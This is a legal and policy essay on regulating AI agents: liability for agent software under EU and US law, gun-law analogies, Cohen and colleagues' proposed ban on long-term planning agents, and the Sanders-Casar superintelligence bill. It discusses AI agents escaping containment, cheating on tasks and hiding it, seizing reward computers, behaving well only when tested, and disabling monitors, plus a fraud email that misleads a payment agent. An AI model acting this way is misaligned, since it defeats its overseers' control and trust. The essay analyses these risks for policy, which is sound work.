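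*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this problem and raises the opposite policy of slowing down tools that plan well and speeding up agents, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. A legislator who found that too risky would have to limit the planning ability of question-answering models as well, and accept losing good advisers as a result.

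## Legal responsibility when someone else adds the agent software

Suppose a company that rents out flats wants software to pay its bills. A developer has trained a model and offers it as a question-answering system. A programmer has published a free library that runs models in a loop. The company combines the model with the library and connects them to its bank account, and a clerk tells the resulting agent to pay all the bills due that month. A fraudster has sent an email claiming that the gas supplier has new bank details, and the agent pays €30,000 into the fraudster's account. Weeks later, during a frost, the unpaid supplier cuts off the gas. The pipes burst, and a tenant loses her furniture and spends a week in hospital with hypothermia.

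The tenant's easiest claim is against the company, because a landlord who must provide heating must do so no matter who or what pays the bills. The clerk will probably pay nothing, since employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. Courts are unlikely to excuse a business that blames its software. Riedl and Desai mention a chatbot that promised an Air Canada passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Air Canada argued in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

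The other parties matter if the company can't pay the tenant or wants its €30,000 back. Contracts often decide whether it can recover the money. Since November 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has made phone calls for users in the United States, and the terms of use make the user the "caller of record", solely responsible for the call, according to *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* on the German legal blog Digitalisierung & Recht. Such terms can divide the cost between xAI and its customer, but they don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the person who answers the phone or the tenant.

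### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them, but it does not compensate victims. Most of the duties fall on a system's provider, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work, so a private person who runs an agent at home is not one. The landlord company is both provider and deployer, because it built an agent and put it into use for itself. If it had bought a finished agent, it would normally be only a deployer.

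The model has its own provider, the developer. The European Commission takes the preliminary view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply to agents.

Under the Act, a business that builds an agent on somebody else's open-weight model becomes the provider of a new system. This answers Osmond and Jego's argument that the division between provider and deployer collapses in such cases because the business has fundamentally changed what the system can do. But the provider role brings few duties unless the system is "high-risk", a category that depends mostly on what people use the system for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that an agent that processes invoices becomes high-risk if it also assesses creditworthiness. Paying the gas bill would not make it high-risk.

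Article 25 covers people who change a system after its release. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank that received input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to filter job applicants. That company becomes a provider even though it has changed nothing inside the system it licensed. But Article 25 does not apply to the landlord, which adds a loop and a bank connection. A tool-only mandate would need nearly the opposite result, because the landlord is the one that added the agent software.

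The rule also assumes that somebody chose the new purpose. CERRE points out that an agent with broad access to a company's systems may end up doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. For example, the landlord's agent, told to reduce late rent, might start scoring tenants by how likely they are to pay. CERRE thinks the Commission may need to issue guidance on who is responsible in such cases.

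Amendments in July 2026 specified that the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A mandate that copied this exception would let a developer meet its duty by writing "not for use as an agent" in its terms. The developer has some ability to enforce that term when it hosts the model and can cut off a customer who ignores it, but very little once anyone can download the model.

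### The threshold of one third of the training compute

A business can also become the provider of a model by modifying it enough. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, this applies only to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

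Adding agent software to a model never reaches this threshold because it involves no training. Under the guidelines, even the author of the agent program that let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test would not count as having modified the model.

Even retraining a model to act falls far below the threshold. Shen and colleagues spent $2,000 retraining Qwen 3-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. The Commission's formula estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so the original training took roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, and the threshold is a third of that, about 2.3 × 10^24. If chips that perform 10^15 operations a second rent for $2 an hour, $2,000 buys at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations, less than one six-hundredth of the threshold.

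The European Commission deliberately set the threshold this high. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy burden. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a lawyer could argue that the wider test of changed capabilities also covers scaffolding. That argument is weak because the test concerns changes to the model, and scaffolding does not change the model.

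The guidelines shift responsibility in one other case, when a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out the use of its model there and a business builds the model into a product for the EU anyway. The business then becomes the model's provider, so a small firm could have to document a network it did not train and cannot inspect.

Providers of the largest models, those classed as having systemic risk, must already consider agentic use when they manage that risk. The European Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding which models belong in that class.

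### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products put on the market or into use after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product, including software accessed over the internet. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. The tenant can therefore claim for her illness and her furniture, but the company cannot use the directive to recover its €30,000.

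She can sue the company as the agent's manufacturer, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that develops a product for its own use. She can also sue the model developer as the maker of a defective component. The model developer has a defence if the defect lay in the design of the finished agent, such as the lack of an approval step for new bank details.

It is harder to decide whether the model itself was defective. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and the foreseeable effects of other products people will use with it. A developer in 2026 could hardly claim that it didn't foresee a customer putting its model in a loop. The tenant could therefore argue that a model so easily fooled by an email is defective even if the developer sold it only to answer questions. The developer would reply that such emails fool people too, which is why companies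 check new bank details by phone.

The library's author is probably not liable. The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity, and a company that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects. It is less clear whether this exclusion covers open-weight models, because commercial companies publish many of them, often to attract customers to paid services. A court may have to decide whether such a free release is a commercial activity.

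Someone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into use, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Adding a bank connection could easily meet this test, although it uses no training compute. The test may discourage developers from covering the loop in their risk assessments, because doing so weakens their argument that the customer's change was substantial. CERRE notes a similar incentive in the AI Act, where how broadly a provider defines the scope of its first assessment determines who has to repeat it later.

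If several firms are liable, the tenant can recover the full amount from any of them, and the firms then settle among themselves how much each owes. None of them can use its terms of use to avoid her claim.

The company has to pursue its own loss under contract law or national negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses with Jahangir the gaps this left and the case for a new law.

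### Component suppliers and modified products in US law

If the flats were in the United States, the tenant's claim against the developer would depend on state law. Many states follow some version of the component-supplier rule, which makes a component's supplier liable for harm caused by the finished product if either the component was itself defective, or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. Under this rule, a valve maker does not have to become an expert in every machine that contains its valves.

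Under the rule, an AI developer that publishes its model's weights and never speaks to the landlord has taken no part in the integration, while one whose engineers help set up the landlord's agent, perhaps by recommending an approval step, has moved closer to liability. Drafters of a mandate should avoid repeating this awkward result, since they want developers to give that sort of advice.

A federal court in Florida applied the component rule to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A 14-year-old boy had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app and killed himself. His mother sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging that Google had contributed its language technology to the app. In May 2025 the judge allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had considered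 the case. The app was a chatbot, not an agent, and no US appeal court appears to have divided liability between a model's developer and someone else who wrote the scaffolding.

Older machinery cases show how courts treat manufacturers when a customer alters their product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a danger that the employer had created. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the same court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about modifications it can foresee. A developer in New York might therefore have no duty to make its model impossible to convert into an agent, but might have to warn customers about the dangers of doing so.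 Courts in other states give foreseeable modification and misuse more weight when they judge a product's design.

California's Assembly Bill 316, now Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so no party in the chain can use that defence. The state's labour federation supported the bill, while TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

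The prohibition is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The developer can therefore argue that it could not foresee a bank connection without an approval step, and that the landlord was at fault for leaving that step out. The landlord can reply that the developer should have trained its model to distrust the email. AB 316 stops both from blaming the agent but does not determine how liability is divided between them.

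It also doesn't need a definition of an agent. Its definition of AI is about as broad as the EU's. Nobody has to decide whether the landlord's system acted "on its own", because the answer no longer helps a defendant.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. It would hold a deployer liable as if it were the developer when the deployer substantially modifies a system or deliberately misuses it. As in Europe, the deployer's liability would then depend largely on whether adding an agent loop counts as a substantial modification.

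### Laws against things that are "readily converted"

Liability starts after someone has been hurt, so a legislator who wants to keep the components of an agent off the market needs a definition that covers things that are not yet agents. US firearms law has had definitions like this for decades, and the Supreme Court has recently ruled on two of them.

Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) concerned the bump stock, an accessory that lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil. The shooter keeps one finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand, so that the trigger strikes the finger hundreds of times a minute. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and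 Explosives (ATF) classified them as machine guns. The Supreme Court rejected that classification by six votes to three. It reasoned that the trigger still resets for every shot, so each shot takes a separate function of the trigger. It also found that the rifle did not fire automatically, because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward.

An autonomy cap could fail in the same way. Suppose a statute bans software that takes more than one action "on a single human command". A vendor could sell a program that requires pressing Enter before every payment, and a clerk could hold the key down. Each payment would have its own keystroke, and the agent would work at nearly full speed. To cover this, a drafter has to define the result, such as payments that nobody reviewed, as well as the mechanism.

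The definition in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) was broader. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that will, is designed to, or "may readily be converted to" fire a projectile with an explosive. A 2022 ATF rule applied this definition to kits of parts for home-made guns. One kit, "Buy Build Shoot", contained everything needed for a pistol, and a person who had never seen it before assembled a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. The Court rejected a challenge to the whole rule by seven votes to two. It left open whether some kits are too incomplete or too hard to assemble to fall under the Act.

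The ATF judges "readily" by eight factors. The table applies them to a model that only answers questions.

| Factor | Turning the model into an agent |
|---|---|
| Time | An afternoon at most for a simple version |
| Ease | About a dozen lines of code |
| Expertise | Basic programming, or a chatbot that writes the code |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer for a hosted model, a costly one for a large open-weight model |
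| Availability of parts | Free loop software, although a bank may refuse the connection |
| Expense | Often less than a dollar a task |
| Scope of the changes | None to the model itself |
| Feasibility without damage | The model still works as an adviser afterwards |

Nearly every factor suggests that a capable model can "readily" be turned into an agent. In 1973, a federal appeals court held that a gun was readily restorable as a machine gun even though the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. If "readily" had the same meaning for AI, the definition would cover every capable model, so a ban on agents would also ban AI that only gives advice. The 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has the same problem because it extends to systems that "can easily be modified".

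The word "readily" works for guns partly because objects differ so much in how easily they can be converted. A machinist needs days to turn a block of steel into a pistol, while a finished kit takes minutes. The gun definition also covers only things that are already "weapons." Limiting a law to "AI systems" would exclude none of the models that matter, and all of them are about equally easy to convert into agents. A statute could require models to resist conversion, for instance by refusing to output commands, but users of open-weight models could cheaply train the refusals away.

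Three narrower versions would leave some models lawful. The first, based on the facts of *VanDerStok*, would ban selling a model as a kit with a loop, connections to outside systems and instructions for joining them. It would cover the agent toolkits that leading developers offer, but a customer could still get the model from one supplier and the loop from another.

A ban on conversion parts is less promising. The machine-gun law covers a single part only if it is "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon, and hardly any agent software has only one use. Developers also use libraries such as LangChain to build ordinary chatbots, and the loop is among the first things programming students learn. If the law dropped the word "solely", it would cover much innocent code.

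The most workable rule is probably one that bans a combination of parts. US law treats a set of parts as a machine gun if one person has all of them and could assemble a machine gun from them. A tool-only mandate could likewise forbid anyone to have a model above a certain capability together with software that carries out its output and live credentials for someone else's system. An investigator could check that person's computers for each of the three. The rule would apply to whoever combined them, and the developer could go on selling a model that gives advice.

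### Who should carry the duty

Supporters of a duty on developers can point out that there are few developers, that they know their models' weaknesses, and that they can usually afford to pay. Criminal law strengthens the case, because without such a duty there may be nobody to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. The user did not want the crime, the developer could not predict it, and software cannot have a guilty mind. Krook would make developers responsible for systemic risks and harm to the public, partly through offences that require no proof of intent. Krook would also hold users strictly liable for commonly known risks and punish anyone who knowingly bypasses a model's safeguards.

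Making developers legally responsible for every agent that others build with their models would probably end the open release of capable models wherever the law applied. A company cannot recall weights it has published or see what people do with them, so it would be sensible not to publish. People could still download older models and those that foreign companies release.

The alternative is to put the duty on the integrator, the business that combines the model with the agent software. Only the landlord knew which account the agent could empty and could require a phone call before it paid money to new bank details. Osmond and Jego argue that poor definitions place liability on people who do not control the risk. Under this approach, open-weight release could continue almost unchanged. The weakness is that there are many integrators, some have no money, and none can see how the developer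 trained the model. The right to sue a bankrupt landlord would be worthless if the harm were an AI system escaping human control.

Most existing law shares responsibility in some way, but this works better for hosted models than for open ones. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on what help the suppliers will give. Its exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that hosts its model already has a contract with every customer and can add these terms to it. The publisher of an open-weight model may have thousands of anonymous downloaders, with whom it could not sign agreements.

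For hosted models, a mandate could forbid integrators from running agents and require the developer to warn customers, stop selling agent kits, and cut off accounts it finds running agents. For open-weight models, the developer's role could be little more than providing documentation and a warning. Legislators would then have to trust integrators or forbid the release of models above a certain capability level.

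## A ban on long-term planning agents

One proposal would forbid anyone to build the most dangerous systems, which avoids the question of who connected a model to a bank account. In the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) wrote that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Michael Cohen is a computer scientist at Berkeley and Noam Kolt is a legal scholar. Their co-authors were Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell.

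They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm "designed to produce plans" and to rank plan A above plan B when it expects plan A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". This definition doesn't require the system to act. A program that prints a ten-year plan for somebody else to carry out can meet it, so the ban would forbid some systems that a tool-only mandate allows.

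Whether a system is "sufficiently capable" would depend on the resources used to train it, not on a test score. As Osogami quotes the article, a system counts as dangerously capable if developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". Cohen described the procedure in September 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. Regulators would list the abilities that would let a system escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate what computing power and kind of training could produce them. A developer could not get below this threshold by training its model to underperform on a test.

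Osogami points out that the article gives no figure for the line. Cohen suggested that it might be 10 to the twenty-something operations or 10 to the thirty-something, depending on how the next few years went. That range runs from far below to far above the roughly 4 × 10^25 operations that Osogami estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

The proposal also includes mandatory reporting and production controls, meant to stop people from building such agents unlawfully. For other countries, Cohen suggested treaties with compliance checks, or limits on exports of the relevant hardware. A fine would come too late after a system had escaped, so penalties would have to apply to earlier steps, such as an unreported training run.

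### The argument for a ban

The case for the ban has four steps:

1. A capable enough system that maximises a long-run goal has reason to put itself beyond human control.
2. Such a system can behave well whenever it detects a test, and a fully realistic test would give it a real chance to escape.
3. Testing therefore cannot show that the system is safe, and nobody has another method that can.
4. Nobody should build a system that might escape control permanently and that nobody can show to be safe.

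### The incentive to escape control

Suppose a company trains an agent on a score that its finance director enters each month. The agent can earn high scores by keeping the accounts in order or by seizing the computer that records the score. Once the agent is able to seize the computer, doing so earns higher scores than keeping the accounts in order, because the director can no longer enter a low score or switch the agent off.

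Cohen had worked out this argument in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. It assumes an agent that forms theories about the world at least as well as people do and gathers information whenever that is worthwhile. The agent must also be unable to rule out in advance that tampering with its score would benefit it, be able to test this without losing much, and have some way to succeed. After a takeover, its main incentive would be to make interruption less likely. The probability of interruption never reaches zero, so more energy would always help a little, and Cohen considers human extinction a likely side effect.

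The length of the horizon matters a great deal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that only agents that value the future highly, and for which confrontation is cheap relative to the risk of shutdown, gain from confronting people. A simple calculation shows why. Let an agent earn one point a day, with a chance p each day that people shut it down for good, and let γ be the weight it gives tomorrow's point relative to today's. If escape costs C points and always succeeds, the gain from escaping is

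1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) − C

Suppose an agent earns one point per step and has a 1% chance (p) of being shut down at each step unless it escapes. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, escaping gains it less than one point. With γ at 0.999, escaping gains it about 909 points. If escaping also means losing 50 points, only the agent with the higher γ would escape.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar argument about nearly any goal that takes time to achieve, since a person's power to intervene lowers the chance of achieving it. But the paper concedes that the argument does not cover short-sighted systems or systems whose goals end with each task, and that an agent with an incentive may not act on it. The first concession barely weakens the case for the ban, because the definition already requires a long horizon. The second weakens it more, because models learn from imperfect training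 and may never become the consistent maximisers that the theory describes.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. Most of the experiments used artificial settings, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

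*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, describes incidents from that year in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. These cases are good evidence that agents will get round controls to finish a job, but weaker evidence that an agent would try to secure control permanently.

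A planner with the right values would have no such incentive. In the *Formal Analysis*, an agent whose values put an enormous penalty on disobeying people never gains from confrontation. Cohen agrees that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", though he says nobody knows how to make one.

Others doubt that an escape would succeed. *AI will change the world but won't take it over* argues that people facing a system that plans its own strategy will have powerful AI tools of their own, including ones with only short-term goals. Cohen accepts that the ability an agent needs to escape depends on the world it is in, and that people could make escape harder or easier. A regulator would therefore have to revise the threshold as defences changed, which is hard if the statute fixes a number.

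### Why testing might not work

A tester cannot give a dangerous agent a real opportunity to take over, because the agent might take it. The alternative is to trick the agent into thinking a simulation is real. Cohen expects this to work on each generation of agents until one sees through the trick, realises that only well-behaved systems get released, and behaves well. By then, hundreds of papers on weaker agents could have reported that the method works.

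The evidence that models recognise tests is mixed. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", partly because the best-designed study found evidence against it. More generous scoring could have reversed that verdict. Needham and colleagues' experiment with test transcripts suggests that models can recognise tests. These findings do not settle claims about much more capable planners.

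A stronger objection is that testers can examine more than an agent's behaviour. Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can read an agent's intermediate reasoning and run experiments on it that would be impossible with a human employee. He also warns that the reasoning may not reflect what the system is doing, and that attempts to reverse-engineer language models had mostly involved very small ones. Better methods of this kind would weaken the case for a ban more than better behavioural tests would.

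Uuk and colleagues partly support Cohen, saying that realistic tests for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. But this also makes Cohen's argument hard to refute, because even a spotless test record would not count as evidence of safety. Only a theory of why a design is safe could justify lifting the ban, and LawZero's bound on dangerous Predictors is an early attempt at one.

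### Whether a ban follows

There are milder policies than a ban, even if nobody can test these systems. Osogami accepts the argument against building long-term planners but would regulate agents by how many actions they take unsupervised. Cohen himself proposes a "boxed" agent that works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward from the current episode. When a person inside presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may be able to predict how its advice will affect the outside world, but nothing that happens there can change its reward. Cohen admits that such a system would be inconvenient for businesses that need it to interact constantly with the outside world.

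He also accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems. He does not expect anyone to define the dangerous ones precisely, and thinks governments can't wait until someone does. Uuk and colleagues have similar worries but want sustained investment in evaluation, and they tell regulators with limited resources not to neglect risks that have better evidence behind them. The disagreement depends largely on how soon the dangerous systems might arrive. Waiting for better evidence does little harm if they are a decade away, but a regulator who expects them next year may never get that evidence.

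### Four systems under the definition

A chess engine that searches through possible moves produces plans and ranks them by how likely they are to win. Whether its planning horizon is long depends on whether a court counts moves or hours, so a statute should specify real-world time. A neural network that proposes a move instantly is harder to classify. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this implicit planning, because the network has learned to choose good moves without comparing alternatives during play. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, represents long-term consequences. Two equally strong chess programs could therefore fall on opposite sides of the definition. The resource threshold would exempt both, because neither needs nearly as much computing power as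 a large language model.

A logistics optimiser that schedules a supermarket's lorries for the coming year fits the definition almost exactly. It may have had no training, in which case a threshold based on training compute would exempt it. The exemption is right, but a better reason for it is that the optimiser's model of the world contains only lorries, roads and warehouses, so it cannot plan to disable an off-switch. The law could reflect this by limiting the ban to systems that plan with a general model of the world.

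A chatbot trained on short conversations would be lawful, since each of its rewards depends on a single exchange. It would remain lawful when a user asked for a ten-year business plan, because its training never rewarded plans for succeeding over ten years. Cohen calls such chatbots reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", that get most of their ability from imitating human text.

A reply in the comments on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* describes how a short-horizon system could become a long-horizon one. Suppose a model that writes code for a business learns to produce work that looks good to a reviewer but fails a week later. The developer would naturally respond by rewarding it for results a week later. If the model then finds ways to look good for a week, the developer may wait a month. Each correction is sensible, but together they lengthen the model's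 horizon. A statute could limit this by setting a maximum number of days between an output and the last event that affects the reward for it.

**A coding agent that works for days toward a stated goal** is the most commercially important case. It makes plans and prefers those that serve the user's goal, and the leading models behind such agents would exceed many plausible resource thresholds. Its developer would say that days are not a "long time horizon" and that its rewards stop when the task ends, as they do for Cohen's boxed agent. But the coding agent is not confined to a box, so during the task it can reach other computers, and it has an incentive to disable any monitor that would keep it from finishing.

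The quoted definition doesn't specify how long "long" is, so a court could decide either way. This ambiguity made little practical difference in 2024, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats plans that span minutes, hours or days as a defining ability of AI agents. A limit of one day would ban products that many programmers use. A limit of one year would allow those products, but it would also allow any agent that could do serious damage within a month.

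### Planning that nobody designed

The words "designed to" raise a separate problem, because a system may learn to plan even if its developer never intended it to. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that this is likely. A system that completes long tasks in a messy world has to get past surprises and return to its original target, and a system that does this reliably already behaves much as if it wanted the target. One reply to Soares is that corporations reach long-run goals without any component that wants them, and that agents built from language models seem similar. Under the statute, a developer could use either view to argue that it had designed a helpful assistant and that any planning was a side effect.

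Cohen's summary of the ban in the podcast makes this defence easier, since it applies to systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". Few companies would describe their products that way. A drafter could replace "designed" with "designed or trained", and treat a reward for long-run results as proof of either. The ban would then cover a developer who extends the reward period from a day to a month, however the company describes the product. It would still not cover planning that a model learns by imitation.

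Cohen would exempt models that only imitate people. He reasons that a model that perfectly imitates a human essay writer might need superhuman ability internally, but its essays would be only as good as a person's. He grants that someone might retrain such a model toward another goal and unlock the hidden ability. The exemption is riskier than it looked in 2024, because developers can now cheaply train models on transcripts of AI agents, which are not human behaviour. A sound rule would limit the exemption to models trained only on human data and count the computing power used to train the original model toward the total for any retrained version. Otherwise someone could turn an exempt model into a long-term planner for a few thousand dollars.

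### What the five say now

The article has had a modest academic response, with 32 citations in the Scopus database by mid-2026. Cohen complained in 2024 that most academics who disagreed called the subject speculation or said they worried more about something else, without finding fault in the argument. That is one side's account, and Osogami, for one, engaged with the argument in detail. Cohen was still presenting the proposal at Oxford in December 2024. The five do not appear to have published a revised definition.

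Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* assumes that agents will be widely used. He recommends making them serve more than their immediate users, making their activity visible to outsiders, and assigning liability for harm. Hadfield has worked on the infrastructure for identifying and registering agents, which is still missing. Cohen now appears on LawZero's website, which says he mostly looks for agent designs that break the assumptions of his own argument, "with some success".

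Bengio remains closest to the original position. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called autonomous agents the central threat and asked for treaties and guardrails like those for nuclear weapons.

Russell now frames his proposal as certification. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Guardian article, describes his objection to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development. Russell compares AI with aircraft, which may not enter service until they have passed every test and the government has certified them, even if that takes more than a year. Certification sounds milder than a ban and has a practical advantage, because the developer must prove that a system is safe and a prosecutor need not prove that it is a long-term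 planning agent. But if Cohen is right that no test can show a capable planner to be safe, Russell's rule would keep such systems out of use, just as the ban would.

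## Bills against AI self-improvement and superintelligence precursors

In September 2026, two years after Cohen and colleagues called for a ban on long-term planning agents, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). The bill uses a capability test, banning AI systems for what they are able to do, and people who build them could go to prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Its wording still matters because Casar pointed to it when an interviewer asked how a narrower ban would work.

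### The definition of superintelligence

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligent if it either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

The first definition depends on which people a court uses for comparison. Today's leading models probably outperform an average adult on most written tests, but in Hong's test they fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its staff.

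A ban's scope also depends on whether it covers AI that matches human performance or only AI that exceeds it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same day OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the ban described in the summary would arguably have covered Astra. The bill as introduced might not, because reporters describe it as covering only AI that exceeds human performance.

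Sanders told Cappelletti that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control". The first definition does not require that ability, so a system like Scientist AI would be illegal if it outperformed people at most intellectual work, even if it only ever returned probabilities. The bill would prohibit the strongest tools along with the strongest agents, which is the opposite of what LawZero wants. The second definition is closer to a rule about agents because it covers only systems that can execute a plan as well as make one. A court would still have to decide whether to count connections that a customer could add later.

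The sponsors' summary also covered AI that "can easily be modified to exhibit" these abilities. Judges have decades of cases on how much work a gun can need and still count as "readily" convertible, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. Scaffolding built by others can also change whether a model meets the standard after its release.

The bill is much clearer about its pause on advanced AI, which would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Osogami estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, took about four times that many. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then have to get a charter from the department, submit their plans before development, and get approval before public release.

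### The precursor traits

The bill also prohibits systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026), quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, with a list of six. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to change its own functions. MeriTalk's account of the sponsors' earlier announcement also mentions the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

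Some of these traits are common. Any model that can write a convincing lie on request can deceive. A program that a security firm uses to find holes in its clients' networks has to be able to hack. Help with weapons is a matter of degree, since a good chemistry tutor or a library gives a would-be poisoner some help.

An AI system's ability to change its own functions is harder to classify because it depends partly on permissions. An agent that saves notes to a file and reads them before its next task has arguably changed how it will behave. If an engineer makes the file read-only, the same model loses that ability.

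According to Reason, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one listed trait, and deployment includes use inside the company. A ban on sales alone would miss internal use. The ban on possession would cover somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits, and perhaps a data centre that stores a copy for a customer. The ban on funding could cover a bank that lends to an AI laboratory, or an investor who buys newly issued shares.

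Reason also reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under the usual American definition, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A researcher who suspected that a model could automate AI research and used it without checking might therefore go to prison, while one who never considered the possibility would not. This gives companies a reason to avoid outside evaluations, because a report that a model speeds up research is evidence that its recipients knew it did. A legislature could remove that reason by requiring the evaluations.

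People who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. According to the sponsors' summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution), and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* defends the general approach of banning precursors. It argues that a law that defines dangerous AI by the catastrophe it causes can only act too late, so the law should forbid risky earlier states, as nuclear treaties do. But it also argues that the thresholds must be precise, and the pause at 10^25 operations is the only provision of the bill that clearly has a precise threshold.

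### Objections and the sponsors' answers

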